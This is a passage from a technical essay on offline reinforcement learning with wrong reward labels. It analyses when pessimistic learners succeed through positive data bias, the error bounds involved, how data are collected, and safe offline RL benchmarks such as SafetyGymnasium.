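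The usual theory covers only the benefit of high coverage, and experiments with correct rewards often support this view. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) compared high-coverage datasets with high-quality ones and found that coverage could matter much more than quality, because it helps a policy handle the states it reaches when it runs.

*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) found that in factory scheduling, policies trained on random schedules outperformed policies trained on better schedules from a genetic algorithm. Scheduling is an especially clean case for two reasons. The reward for each step is minus the increase in the completion time so far, so the rewards add up to exactly the scheduling objective. All schedules for a given problem also take the same number of steps, so a learner gains nothing by preferring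 long episodes. Van Remmerden and colleagues point out that random data are usually the weakest source in robotics and Atari games, where rewards are often sparse or only approximate and random policies tend to fail early.

Negating the rewards reversed the advantage of varied data in one of the comparisons by Li and colleagues. They trained ATAC to control a simulated hopping robot and scored it on a scale where 100 is expert level. On data from a single mediocre policy, it scored 84.8 with true rewards and 91.5 with negated ones. On more varied data from several policies, it scored 101.5 with true rewards but only 48.1 with negated ones. The datasets differ in more than coverage, so this is not a controlled test, but the result is in the direction the definition predicts.

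### Is offline learning "doubly robust"?

Li and colleagues call offline learning doubly robust: provided that the data cover the best policy, a pessimistic learner does well if the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. The name comes from a method for estimating how much a new decision rule would earn, using the logs of an old one. In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), Dudík, Langford and Li combine a guess ρ̂ of an action's average reward with a guess p̂ of how often the old rule chose that action. Their estimate starts from ρ̂ and adds a correction of (observed reward − ρ̂)/p̂ whenever the log contains the action that the new rule would take. If the true values are ρ and p, the average error for that action is

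(ρ̂ − ρ)(1 − p/p̂),

which is zero if either guess is right. Two fairly good guesses also give a small error. With ρ = 0.6, ρ̂ = 0.8, p = 0.5 and p̂ = 0.4, the estimate is off by only 0.05, while ρ̂ alone is off by 0.2.

Offline learning has no such product of errors. On the wide dataset, a learner with enough data makes the same choice whether the labels favour "right" by a total of 0.01 or 2, and its true regret is 2 in both cases.

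The two alternatives are also one condition, because a correct reward already satisfies the definition of positive data bias if the data cover π⋆, whatever else they contain. Suppose the class contains only the true reward and the data cover π⋆. Then π⋆ itself solves the constrained problem, every δ-approximate solution has a true regret of at most δ, and ε = 0. The trade-off is therefore between the size of the reward class and the variety of behaviour that the data allow. The data can contain almost anything if the class is small and accurate, but if the class is unrestricted, every policy that stays within the data must be good.

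This differs from analyses in which errors in the reward and gaps in the data add up. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies a setting where people label only some of the data and a learned reward model labels the rest. It splits the performance gap into two terms, one that depends on the offline data and one that depends on uncertainty about the reward. The sum is small only if both terms are, so favourable data cannot make up for a poor reward. In Li and colleagues' result it can, but the data must meet a much stronger condition.

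*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained an offline learner to dose insulin, using data from simulated patients and negating varying shares of the reward labels. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were negated. The paper suggests that pessimism may explain this robustness, and that the goals it measured were probably close to those of the demonstrator who produced the data. If a learner in effect averages the labels, negating a share w of them turns the reward r into (1 − 2w)r, which has the wrong sign once w exceeds one half. Good results beyond that point need another explanation, and a favourable dataset is a plausible one.

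But positive data bias does not explain the failure at 100%, because labels that are 80% wrong average to −0.6r, which has the same constrained solutions as −r. A limited amount of pessimism might explain why the two cases differ. In the five-state problem, a learner needs a penalty above 2 to resist −r on the narrow dataset but only above 1.2 to resist −0.6r.

### How much the condition assumes

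The last step of the proof is a substitution, and for the unrestricted class the definition does largely assume what the theorem concludes. The argument for that class is that the learner stays within the data's support and that every policy that stays there is good. The definition assumes the second claim, so the theorem's contribution is the first, which is the survival instinct.

No weaker condition can also guarantee a true regret of at most ε for every admissible algorithm. Suppose a policy is the best under r̃ among those that stay inside the support, but its true regret is above ε. An algorithm that returns this policy has no regret relative to any policy inside the support, under r̃ or any other reward that matches the labels. In a finite problem, this makes the algorithm admissible, so an admissible algorithm can return a policy whose true regret is above ε.

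The condition also differs from assuming that the data are good. In the narrow dataset, 70% of the turns at S go the wrong way, yet ε is 0. Li and colleagues stress that the reverse is also possible. If an expert goes left 99% of the time and right the rest, and every episode is complete, imitation does very well, with a regret of 0.02. But ε is still 2 for the unrestricted class, because "right" is in the data and some labels favour it.

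### Checking it without the true reward

The definition depends on the true reward, which the designer does not know, so nobody can compute ε from the recorded states, actions and labels alone.

One reply is that people can often judge behaviour that they cannot score. To establish that ε = 0 on the narrow dataset, they only need to know that going left is best, and don't have to assign a number to each step. Knowing how the data were produced may also help, for example if a competent supervisor stopped every episode that was going badly, and there are sufficient conditions of this kind.

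Such judgements become harder as problems grow. A policy within the support may join pieces of different episodes into a route that nobody recorded from start to finish, so approving every recorded episode does not mean approving every such policy. Li and colleagues also propose an empirical score based on the true returns of policies trained with wrong labels. But computing this score requires the true reward, and it covers only a few candidates from a class that may be infinite. They list a measure that does not require training policies as future work.

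### One bad action in the record

One record is enough to put something in the support, so a single episode can change ε sharply. Suppose the supervisor of the narrow dataset overlooks one of the 70 right-going episodes, and it runs to its end. B1 and B2 then have one record each, so they are in the support, and ε for the unrestricted class rises from 0 to 2.

A single record rarely changes what a pessimistic learner does, because most algorithms penalise rare actions as well as missing ones. For example, if the labels are 1 − r and the learner subtracts 3.2/√n for each step with n records, as in the earlier choice between two options, "left" scores about −1.8 and "right" about −4.8, so the learner still goes left.

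This protection fades as the dataset grows. With ten times as many episodes and the same rate of oversight, B1 and B2 have ten records each. "Left" now scores about −0.6 and "right" about −0.1, so the learner chooses "right". More data from the same source made the outcome worse because the learner became confident enough to follow the false labels.

PQI's frequency threshold b avoids the problem at first. But the proof that PQI is admissible requires b to shrink roughly in proportion to N^(−1/4) as the dataset size N grows, so any action with a fixed positive frequency eventually passes the threshold. A designer could keep b fixed, but this might also exclude rare good actions.

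Support is an even weaker constraint when actions are continuous. Li and colleagues produced most of their robot-arm data by adding Gaussian noise to a scripted policy. Gaussian noise gives every action a positive density, so with unlimited data the support would include every action in almost any state the arm can reach. The formal constraint would then exclude very little, so any caution in the trained policies must come from the data being sparse in places.

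Function approximation changes the meaning of coverage again. With linear models, a common approach describes each state-action pair by a feature vector φ and measures coverage through the sum of φφᵀ over the recorded steps, as in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Coverage then depends on whether the data vary in the directions that a policy's features take. Records with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) also cover a pair with features (1, 1), even if that pair never occurs in the data. This helps when the labels are correct, but when they are wrong, it weakens the deterrent that missing records provide. If a model's features for B1 nearly match those for G1, it will give both states nearly the same value, and the missing records at B1 will no longer discourage a right turn.

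Li and colleagues note that their analysis also works with other costs, as long as the cost is zero on the support and positive outside it. The cost could therefore grow with distance from the data, but it could not penalize bad actions that appear only rarely in the data.

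## Three kinds of dataset that meet the condition

Computing ε requires the true reward, but a designer may know enough about where the labels or recordings came from to bound it. Li and colleagues prove such bounds for labels that rank policies almost correctly, for recordings of an expert, and for recordings that stop when things go badly. If the labels rank policies well, the data can be varied. Expert and interrupted recordings have to be more selective, but they work with any labels between −1 and 1.

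### The performance difference lemma

Most of the proofs use one identity. Let V^σ(s) be the average return of a policy σ from state s onwards, and let Q^σ(s, a) be the average return from taking action a in s and following σ afterwards. The difference Q^σ(s, a) − V^σ(s) is the advantage of a. It is the average gain from taking a once instead of following σ throughout, and it is negative if a gives a lower average return than σ. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses advantages to work out how much a policy improves when it chooses better actions in most states but not all.

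The performance difference lemma holds for any two policies π and σ:

J_r(π) − J_r(σ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q^σ(s, a) − V^σ(s) ].

The average runs over the state-action pairs that π visits, weighted by its occupancy measure. With a finite horizon, H replaces 1/(1 − γ).

To see why it holds, let an agent follow π for the first t steps and σ after that. Raising t by one replaces a single action of σ with one of π, which changes the return by the average advantage of that action. Raising t from zero until π chooses every action turns σ into π, so these changes add up to the whole difference in return between the two policies.

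In the five-state problem, let σ be "left". Then V^σ(S) = 3 and Q^σ(S, right) = 1, so the right turn has an advantage of −2. Every other state has only one action, whose advantage is zero. The lemma therefore attributes the entire loss from "right" to S, although the missing rewards are at B1 and B2. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as a version of credit assignment, the tracing of a result back to the decisions that caused it.

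### Labels that rank policies almost correctly

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide a learner, such as points for getting closer to a goal. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an episode, these additions cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) is left, and the policy has no influence on the starting state s₀. (If episodes end after a fixed number of steps, the potential must also be the same at every possible end.) Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that such shaping never changes which policy is best. They also proved that, apart from positive scaling, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best unless one knows more about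 the environment. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, potential-based shaping preserves the whole ordering of policies by return.

Li and colleagues allow the labels to differ from a shaped version of the true reward by a small error. For each candidate r̃ there must be a function h of the state such that

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s)

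is within ε₁ of r̃(s, a) on the support and within some finite ε₂ elsewhere. If the data also cover the best policy π⋆, then ε is at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ).

To prove this, let π be any δ-approximate solution of the constrained problem. Its true regret is the same under r̂ as under r, because shaping shifts the returns of π and π⋆ equally. Replacing r̂ with r̃ changes the return of π⋆ by at most ε₁/(1 − γ), because π⋆ stays on the support. It changes the return of π by at most the same amount plus ε₂δ for the time that π spends outside the support. Under r̃, the return of π⋆ exceeds that of π by at most δ, because π⋆ is one of the policies that π† has to match. The regret is therefore at most 2ε₁/(1 − γ) + (1 + ε₂)δ, and the definition of positive data bias absorbs the terms in δ.

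For ε₁ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2, out of a largest possible return of 100. A problem with one state and two recorded actions can reach this limit. If the actions earn 0.51 and 0.49 per step but both are labeled 0.50, a learner can't tell from the labels which is better. Always taking the worse action loses 0.02 × 100 = 2.

The error outside the data, ε₂, does not affect the limit, but the requirement on ε₁ is strict because it applies to every recorded pair rather than to their average.

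The data must cover the best policy, π⋆. Li and colleagues write that data from any policy have infinite positive bias for shaped rewards, but this relies on their assumption that the data cover π⋆. If every recorded episode in the five-state problem moves right, the only policy within the data's support has a regret of 2, even with correct reward labels.

The condition can also be too strict. Halving every label in the wide dataset doesn't change the ranking of policies, so ε = 0. But the best choice of h still leaves an error of ε₁ = 1/6, and the finite-horizon version of the limit, 2Hε₁, is 1. A designer who suspects that only the scale of the labels is wrong should rescale the reward before measuring the error.

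Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly cause more serious trouble. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing afterwards, and a designer adds 0.02 for every step on the way. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever yields a return of 0.02 × 100 = 2, while going straight to the goal yields little more than 1. If the data include a way to wait, a learner that follows the labels never finishes the task. Even the best choice of h leaves an error ε₁ of about 0.01, so the limit is about 2 in a task whose true return cannot exceed 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. A bonus that the agent can collect only once does not accumulate, but it can still change which episodes the reward favours.

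### Recordings of an expert

If the data come from an optimal policy, ε = 0 for every set of labels between −1 and 1. We apply the lemma with σ = π⋆. Every recorded action is one that an optimal policy takes, so its advantage is zero. A policy can therefore lose return only by leaving the support, and a policy whose cost is at most δ loses at most δ/(1 − γ) that way.

A deterministic expert always takes the same action in the same state, but need not be optimal. Let σ be this expert's policy, π_e. Each state in the data has only one recorded action, the expert's, and its advantage relative to π_e is zero by definition. Any policy that stays inside the support therefore behaves exactly like the expert, and ε is at most the expert's regret. If the expert's return is 3 below the best possible, then ε ≤ 3 whatever the labels are.

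This result also holds for suboptimal experts. Li and colleagues state it under the assumption that the data cover π⋆, but their proof never uses that assumption. If the assumption were needed, the result would be trivial, because when the data contain only a deterministic expert's actions, covering π⋆ means that the expert is already optimal.

The argument fails if a suboptimal expert sometimes varies its actions. The expert from the previous section, for example, goes left 99% of the time. V^σ(S) is an average over both turns, 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1 = 2.98, while Q^σ(S, right) is still 1. The right turn is in the data with an advantage of −1.98, so a policy can stay inside the support and do 1.98 worse than the expert.

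The gap can be much larger in longer tasks. Suppose an expert makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a 100-step task, and each mistake adds 1 to the loss and has no later effects. The expert's average loss is 1. A policy that makes one of the recorded mistakes at every step stays inside the support, but its loss is 100. As mistakes become rarer, the expert's average loss falls and becomes less informative about ε.

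An optimal expert may vary its actions freely, because it only chooses between equally good ones. But two deterministic experts who disagree put both of their choices into the support, just as one variable expert does.

According to *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), offline algorithms trained only on expert demonstrations largely ignore the reward and learn much as behaviour cloning does. A poor reward can therefore produce a good policy, which is a problem for researchers who want to use the trained policy to judge a learned reward.

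### Recordings that stop when things go badly

Data from poor policies can also have a positive bias if someone interrupts the bad episodes. Li and colleagues call this length bias, because the good episodes then last longest. It requires every policy with a cost of at most δ to have a true regret of at most (ε′ + O(δ))/(1 − γ). Then ε is of order ε′/(1 − γ) for any labels between −1 and 1.

This nearly restates positive data bias for unrestricted labels, so a collector needs more concrete guidance. Li and colleagues give two rules for intervening, either of which is enough.

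One kind of dataset contains only steps whose true reward is within ε′ of the highest possible reward, R_max. The proof does not need the lemma, because a policy that stays inside the support earns at least R_max − ε′ at every step, and no policy can earn more than R_max. With ε′ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 5 out of 100. The narrow dataset qualifies with ε′ = 0, because all 160 recorded steps earn 1. The wide dataset contains steps that earn 0, so it qualifies only with ε′ = 1, which gives a useless regret bound of 100 out of 100.

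The rule suits tasks such as staying upright, where good behaviour earns a steady reward. It fails when rewards are sparse. For example, if a courier robot earns 1 on delivery and 0 before that, its reward is one point below the maximum for nearly all of a perfect trip.

The alternative is to prevent any action from which even the best policy could not recover well. The paper prints this rule as

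Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s) ≤ ε′ for every recorded pair,

where Q⋆ and V⋆ are the values under the best policy. The sign is the wrong way round. No action has a positive advantage over the best policy, so the left-hand side never exceeds zero and every dataset would pass. The proof uses

V⋆(s) − Q⋆(s, a) ≤ ε′,

which limits how much each recorded action can cost. By the lemma, a policy that stays inside the support then has a regret of at most ε′/(1 − γ). If each action may cost up to 0.02 and γ = 0.99, that is again 2 out of 100, because a policy may make one small mistake at every step.

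This rule allows the courier's unrewarded steps, since each is part of the best route. But the narrow dataset fails it, because the right turn at S reduces the total reward by 2 and the supervisor stopped the recording only after the turn. The dataset would pass only if the supervisor blocked the turn itself.

A more forgiving version covers supervisors who react late. It treats an action as outside the data if the action makes leaving the data later on unavoidable. Suppose that every action which adds less than α to the smallest possible time outside the support costs at most β in true return. Then a policy whose cost is at most δ has a regret of at most

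(β + δ/α)/(1 − γ).

In the narrow dataset, the right turn commits the agent to two steps outside the data. With α = 1, the right turn no longer counts as an inside action, the remaining actions cause no loss, and β = 0. Intervening late increases δ/α. If a bad action leads to a single step outside the data only one time in a hundred, α must be 0.01 or less, so any time outside is multiplied by at least 100.

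### The lava, the key and tasks with a goal

The grid world shows how the length of an episode can stand in for a reward. It satisfies the broader length-bias condition because the data contain no actions after the agent steps into the lava. It meets neither of the intervention rules with a small ε′, although Li and colleagues list it as meeting them. The failed episodes include the step into the lava, which earns −1 when the maximum is 1, and that step lowers the agent's return by roughly 1 compared with the best alternative.

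On the best route, the agent makes eight moves at −0.01 each and then earns 1 for touching the key, which gives the return of 0.92. The key is an absorbing state, where the agent stays and earns 0 until step 20, so the floor value that PEVI gives the lava square never enters the value of a route to the key.

With negated labels, the best route scores −0.92, while stepping into the lava earns 1. If the learner sets its penalty for rare actions to zero, the floor for these labels is −2, so the lava route scores −1 plus 0.01 for each earlier move. The route to the key therefore scores higher, but by less than 0.1.

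An agent that wanders without touching anything would be harder to exclude. If it could wander for all 20 steps, it would last as long as a successful agent, and under negated labels it would score 0.20 while the successful agent scored −0.92. Li and colleagues therefore ended any episode that had not reached the key after 19 steps. This lowers the wandering agent's score to 0.19 − 2 = −1.81, below the successful agent's.

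The same precaution applies to any goal task with a finite horizon. The collector can cut failed episodes at least one step short, or add a final step that only successful episodes reach. Otherwise, a failed episode can be as long as a successful one, and the bias disappears.

With an infinite horizon, the collector can instead mark the goal as terminal. The learner assumes the agent stays in a terminal state forever, so an episode that reaches the goal counts as an endless one inside the data. Even if the goal is labeled −1 at every step, the total is only −1/(1 − γ), and a sufficiently pessimistic learner gives a lower value to any episode that ran out of time. Li and colleagues made this change to Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. In the original version, successes and failures all last 500 steps, and the data in general has no positive bias.

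### Episodes mixed from several policies

For finite horizons, Li and colleagues offer a condition that looks easy to check, because a collector would only have to inspect the episodes that last all H steps. They claim that if every such recorded episode has a return of at least J_r(π⋆) − Hε′, then ε is at most Hε′ for any labels between −1 and 1.

This can fail when the data come from more than one policy, as in the following two-step task, which is not in their paper. The first action is a or b, and both lead to the same state. The second action is c or d. Actions a and c each earn 1, while b and d each earn 1 − η. Half the recorded episodes take a then d, and the other half take b then c.

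| Route | In the data as a whole episode? | True return | Return for η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then c | No | 2 | 2.0 |
| a, then d | Yes | 2 − η | 1.9 |
| b, then c | Yes | 2 − η | 1.9 |
| b, then d | No | 2 − 2η | 1.8 |

Every recorded episode is within η of the best, so the claim implies ε ≤ η. But b and d both occur in the data, so the route "b, then d" stays within the support. If b and d are labelled 1 and a and c are labelled −1, this route is the unique solution of the constrained problem. Its true regret is 2η, so ε is at least twice the claimed limit.

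The proof divides a policy's runs into those that leave the support and those that stay inside it. It then wrongly treats each run that stays inside as one of the full-length recorded episodes. A run can also stay inside by joining parts of different episodes, and nobody has checked the combined run.

The error grows with the horizon, H. Suppose a task has twenty steps and the data come from twenty policies, each of which makes one mistake that loses 0.05, at a different step. Every recorded episode loses 0.05, but a policy that combines all twenty mistakes loses 1. In a task with one starting state and no randomness, the loss cannot grow by more than this factor of H if every recorded episode is complete, because each recorded action then belongs to an episode that the collector has checked and cannot lose more than that whole episode did.

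Interrupted episodes remove even this protection. Suppose that in a three-step task, one policy takes actions a, c and e, which each earn 1. Another policy starts with b, which earns 0 but leads to the same state as a. It then takes d, and the supervisor stops the recording. The only full-length episode is optimal, so the claimed limit is ε = 0. But the route b, c, e is also within the support, and it earns 1 less than the optimal route. The supervisor stopped the episode because of d, which left the earlier mistake b in the data.

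The claim holds if a single policy produced all the data, and if its actions and any decision to stop depended only on the current state and time step. Every route inside the support then has some chance of appearing as a complete episode, so the condition already covers it. The grid world mixes two scripted routes but avoids the problem because every route there that lasts all 20 steps ends at the key.

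### Collecting data so as to create the bias

Better episodes can end up longer than worse ones without anyone planning it. In their summary for a wider audience, Li and colleagues point out that data collectors have limited time, so they often stop and reset an agent that is clearly making no progress. Safety supervisors also cut episodes short to prevent damage.

A collector who wants to create this bias deliberately should stop each episode as close as possible to the mistake that spoils it. Stopping late leaves earlier mistakes in the data, and a learner can join them to a good continuation. If the episodes come from several people or policies, the collector must also judge individual actions, not only approve whole episodes.

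Filtering the data after collection can have some of the same effect. In their experiments on safe control, Li and colleagues deleted every transition that carried a safety cost. The remaining data must still contain at least one complete path through the task, or no policy can stay inside the support. Filtering by outcome is also risky when the environment is random. Suppose an action goes well 95 times and badly 5 times. If the collector deletes the five bad transitions, the action appears to succeed every time. It is better to keep those transitions and delete what came after them, so that the data show the action leading, 5% of the time, to a state where the data stop.

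Terminal marks can create the wrong bias as easily as the right one. Marking a goal as terminal makes reaching it count as staying inside the data forever, but marking a fall as terminal makes lying on the ground count that way too. Before training on wrong labels, Li and colleagues therefore removed the transitions in which the simulated hopping and walking robots fell.

All these measures narrow the data, which is a drawback when the labels are good. Van Remmerden and colleagues point out that a conservative learner trained on narrow data cannot distinguish bad actions from untried ones. But in their scheduling experiments, the advantage of random data shrank or reversed when the episodes were incomplete or the reward no longer matched the objective.

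A collector can test how much a finished dataset depends on its reward labels by training on it twice, once with the best available labels and once with every label set to zero. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* uses these two scores as reference points for each task. If the scores are similar and high, they suggest that performance depends mostly on the data rather than the labels. Similar low scores may only mean that the data are too poor to learn from, as is often the case with purely random behaviour.

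Researchers who study how to learn rewards from human preferences want the opposite kind of dataset, where performance depends on the reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests each dataset with zero, random and negated labels. It treats a dataset as unsuitable if performance stays high with these labels, because performance then can't be used to tell a good learned reward from a bad one.

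## When staying within the data keeps the policy safe

A policy that stays within the data can be safe without performing well, and safety is easier to guarantee. The second half of Li and colleagues' main theorem addresses safety separately by bounding how often the learned policy leaves the data. This bound does not require positive data bias.

### The safety bound

With a discount factor, the bound is

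(1 − γ) Σ γ^t · Prob(the agent has reached a state outside the data by step t) ≤ ι,

where the sum runs over all steps t and ι = δ + κ(δ) + o(1), as in the performance bound. A state is outside the data if the record contains no action there. The term ε does not appear, because the bound follows from the survival instinct alone.

One half of the theorem can hold while the other fails. On the wide dataset with negated labels, the learner moves right and has the largest possible regret, but it never leaves the data. This policy is safe if the bad ground merely earns nothing, but if that ground is dangerous, the bound gives no protection because the data includes it.

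If the agent first leaves the data at step T, the sum on the left-hand side equals γ^T, so the bound limits the average of γ^T. Late departures therefore add little to this average. With γ = 0.99, an agent that is certain to leave at step 500 has an average of only 0.0066, which satisfies a bound of 0.01. The chance of leaving within the first n steps is at most ι/γ^n. For ι = 0.01, this limit is 2.7% for the first 100 steps, but above 100%, and therefore uninformative, for the first 500.

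With a finite horizon, the bound is simply

Prob(the agent ever reaches a state outside the data) ≤ ι.

An episode that leaves the data spends at least one step outside it, so the chance of leaving is at most the average number of steps outside per episode. The survival instinct limits that average, and therefore the chance of leaving. On the narrow dataset, the chance of leaving is half the average.

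### Safe data from unsafe collectors

Staying within the data helps safety only if the data are safe. Li and colleagues state as a corollary that if the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data's support, then with high probability the learned policy visits only safe states. The reward labels can be anything between −1 and 1, as long as the learner is pessimistic enough for those labels.

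The data can be safe even if the people or programs that collected them behaved unsafely. In the narrow dataset, 70 of the 100 episodes were heading for bad ground when the supervisor stopped them. Li and colleagues give the example of a simulated hopping robot whose original controller falls over. The recording ends just as the robot is about to fall, so the data contain no falls.

### Falls that count as staying inside

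This example depends on how the dataset records the end of an episode. If the dataset marks a fall as terminal, lying on the ground counts as staying within the data, so the survival instinct no longer discourages falling.

Suppose every upright step has the label −1 and γ = 0.99. Staying upright forever scores −100. If the fall is marked as terminal, falling on the first step scores only −1 because no further labels follow, so the learner falls as soon as it can. If the dataset has no record of the fall, a learner with the value floor of −200 from the earlier experiments assigns falling a value of −200 and stays upright. Marking the fall as terminal does not cause this problem with the true reward, because the robot earns a bonus for every upright step and a fall ends the bonuses.

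When training on wrong labels, Li and colleagues had to delete the falls themselves, not only the marks, because the D4RL datasets replace the state after a terminal transition with a placeholder. To isolate the deletion's effect, they also trained on the true reward without the falls. On medium-quality data for a walking robot, ATAC's score hardly changed (86.8 with the falls and 86.4 without), but CQL, a popular learner with no admissibility proof, dropped from 81.4 to 2.1. They suggest that CQL's training becomes less stable without terminal signals.

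Someone still has to know which endings are failures, because a recording can end when the agent reaches a goal, falls over or runs out of time, and these call for different treatment. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, record time limits separately from true endings and count physical failures, but not time limits, as safety violations.

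### Learning from labelled violations

Most research on safe offline learning starts from data that contain both safe and unsafe behaviour. Each transition has a reward and a separate safety cost. The learner maximises the average reward while keeping the average total cost below a chosen limit. Many methods also keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes this standard setup.

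Cost labels are hard to write for the same reasons as rewards. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) replaces both with people's judgements of which of two behaviours they prefer and whether each is safe. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns what to avoid from a few examples of unwanted behaviour and a large unlabelled collection, without reward or cost labels.

Unlike all of these methods, the corollary does not need examples of bad behaviour, which Li and colleagues see as its main practical advantage. A developer would not have to collect hateful speech to train a system that avoids it, and a hospital would not have to harm patients to learn how to avoid harming them.

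### States that are safe only for the moment

A state can be safe now and still leave no way to avoid an accident. If a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits a wall, the last recorded state shows no collision, but without the supervisor the robot's momentum would have caused one. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, call such states safe but infeasible.

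Wang and Zhang identify these states by working backwards. They begin with every currently safe state and remove any from which no action is sure to lead to another state in the set. Then they repeat the step with the smaller set. For a robot that needs three steps to brake, the first round removes the states one step from an unavoidable collision, the second removes those two steps away, and so on. The states left at the end form the viability kernel, from which some policy can stay safe indefinitely. From recorded data, the method can reliably recover only the part of the kernel where the recorded behaviour continued safely often enough.

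The corollary requires only a policy that stays within the data from the start, not that every recorded state be in this set. A pessimistic learner should find such a policy by looking ahead to where the records stop, but discounting makes a distant exit count for less. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the floor is again −200. The first route stays within the data forever and has the label −1 at every step. The second has the label 1 at every step and is certain to leave the data after n steps. The first route scores −100 and the second scores 100 − 300 × 0.99^n, which is higher once n reaches 41. The learner then takes the second route, where every recorded state looks safe but the exit is certain. If all the labels were zero, it would take the first route however far away the exit was.

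Xue and colleagues tested how algorithms designed for labelled violations perform when trained only on safe data. They deleted the unsafe data from 17 simulated driving, navigation and movement tasks and set a limit of 10 on the total cost of an episode. Every remaining cost label was zero, so the three main algorithms could learn little about danger. They met the limit on at most 2 of the 17 tasks, and behaviour cloning met it on none.

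The PROCO method adds the missing knowledge from outside the data. A language model turns a written description of the danger into a cost function that is deliberately stricter than necessary. The researchers check this function against 100 unsafe transitions kept for the purpose. PROCO then learns a model of the environment, simulates short continuations from the recorded states, and uses the simulated accidents to find the states from which an accident is unavoidable.

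| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit, alone | With PROCO | Average reward, alone | With PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. These results show that not every offline learner will learn a safe policy from safe data. They do not contradict the corollary, because Xue and colleagues did not test ATAC or PSPI, and nobody has shown that the algorithms in the table are admissible.

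### The test on SafetyGymnasium

Li and colleagues tested the corollary on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated tasks with safety costs. A point-shaped robot or a car must press buttons, reach goals, push objects or move in a circle, each at two levels of difficulty. They deleted every transition with a non-zero cost and ran ATAC and PSPI unchanged on the rest, with three random seeds. For comparison, they used the best specialised algorithm for each task from an earlier benchmark, excluding behaviour cloning. Those algorithms were trained on the full data, including the violations.

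The limit was a total cost of 34.29 per episode. It comes from the benchmark, which divides each algorithm's cost by targets of 20, 40 and 80 and averages the three results. That average is 1 when the cost is 34.29.

| | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets within the limit | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Average reward, all datasets | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Average cost, 12 datasets without circles (limit = 1) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
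| Average cost, 4 circle datasets (limit = 1) | 4.68 | 4.29 | 1.50 |

Outside the circle tasks, the two ordinary learners kept their costs about as low as the specialised algorithms did. This is a good result for such a simple filter, especially since they were compared with whichever specialised algorithm did best on each task. But the ordinary learners earned somewhat less reward. On the six datasets where both ATAC and the specialised algorithm met the cost limit, ATAC earned less on four.

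On the circle tasks, both learners' costs were between 2.4 and 6 times the limit on all four datasets, while the best specialised algorithm met the limit on one and came close on another. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard to learn from. A case study by Xue and colleagues points to a more specific cause. In their version, the robot earns reward for following a circle, but crossing a boundary on the left or right is unsafe. When FISOR had only safe data, it could not tell at which states near the boundary a violation had become unavoidable, and its policy crossed it. With PROCO, the policy committed no violations. The same problem may have affected ATAC and PSPI, since deleting the costly transitions leaves the states just before them in the data.

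ATAC's admissibility proof also does not cover this test, because the proof requires data from whole policies and the test deletes individual transitions. PSPI's proof does not require this, but PSPI did little better on the circles.

The experiment also does not test the boldest part of the corollary, because Li and colleagues used only the true rewards. They needed the cost labels to filter the data, and they chose each learner's settings by running the trained policies and measuring their rewards and costs. A designer who cannot risk a trial run would have to choose the settings some other way.

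### Small averages and single catastrophes

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. If it incurs zero cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 340 in the tenth, it averages 34, which is within the SafetyGymnasium limit. Wang and Zhang point out that limits on expected total cost do not directly guarantee safety throughout an episode.

Li and colleagues' bound is stronger in one way, because its finite-horizon form limits the chance that anything goes wrong during an episode. But it treats all departures from the data alike, whether the agent enters a harmless unfamiliar room or drives off a cliff. It also applies to each episode separately, so if the chance of leaving the data is 0.1% per episode, an agent that runs 10,000 episodes will leave the data in about ten of them.

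Lowering that chance through pessimism alone can require far more data. Under the general bound for VI-LCB, making ι ten times smaller requires roughly 10,000 times as much.

Another option is to check actions while the agent runs. Wang and Zhang train a separate estimator of whether an action keeps the agent in the viable set. If the policy's proposed action fails this check, a fallback rule chooses among other candidates. Their method met the average cost limit on all 17 benchmark tasks. However, it learns from labelled violations, and the benchmark again measures only averages.

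### Harm that the record already contains

The corollary assumes that someone can recognise and remove unsafe states. This is harder when the harm is a pattern across many decisions, each of which looks normal. Suppose a hospital's doctors regularly referred patients with certain symptoms to a specialist, but never those from one ethnic group. A pessimistic learner trained on these records will not refer patients from that group, even if an analyst relabels the data to reward referrals, because the data contain no referrals of patients from that group.

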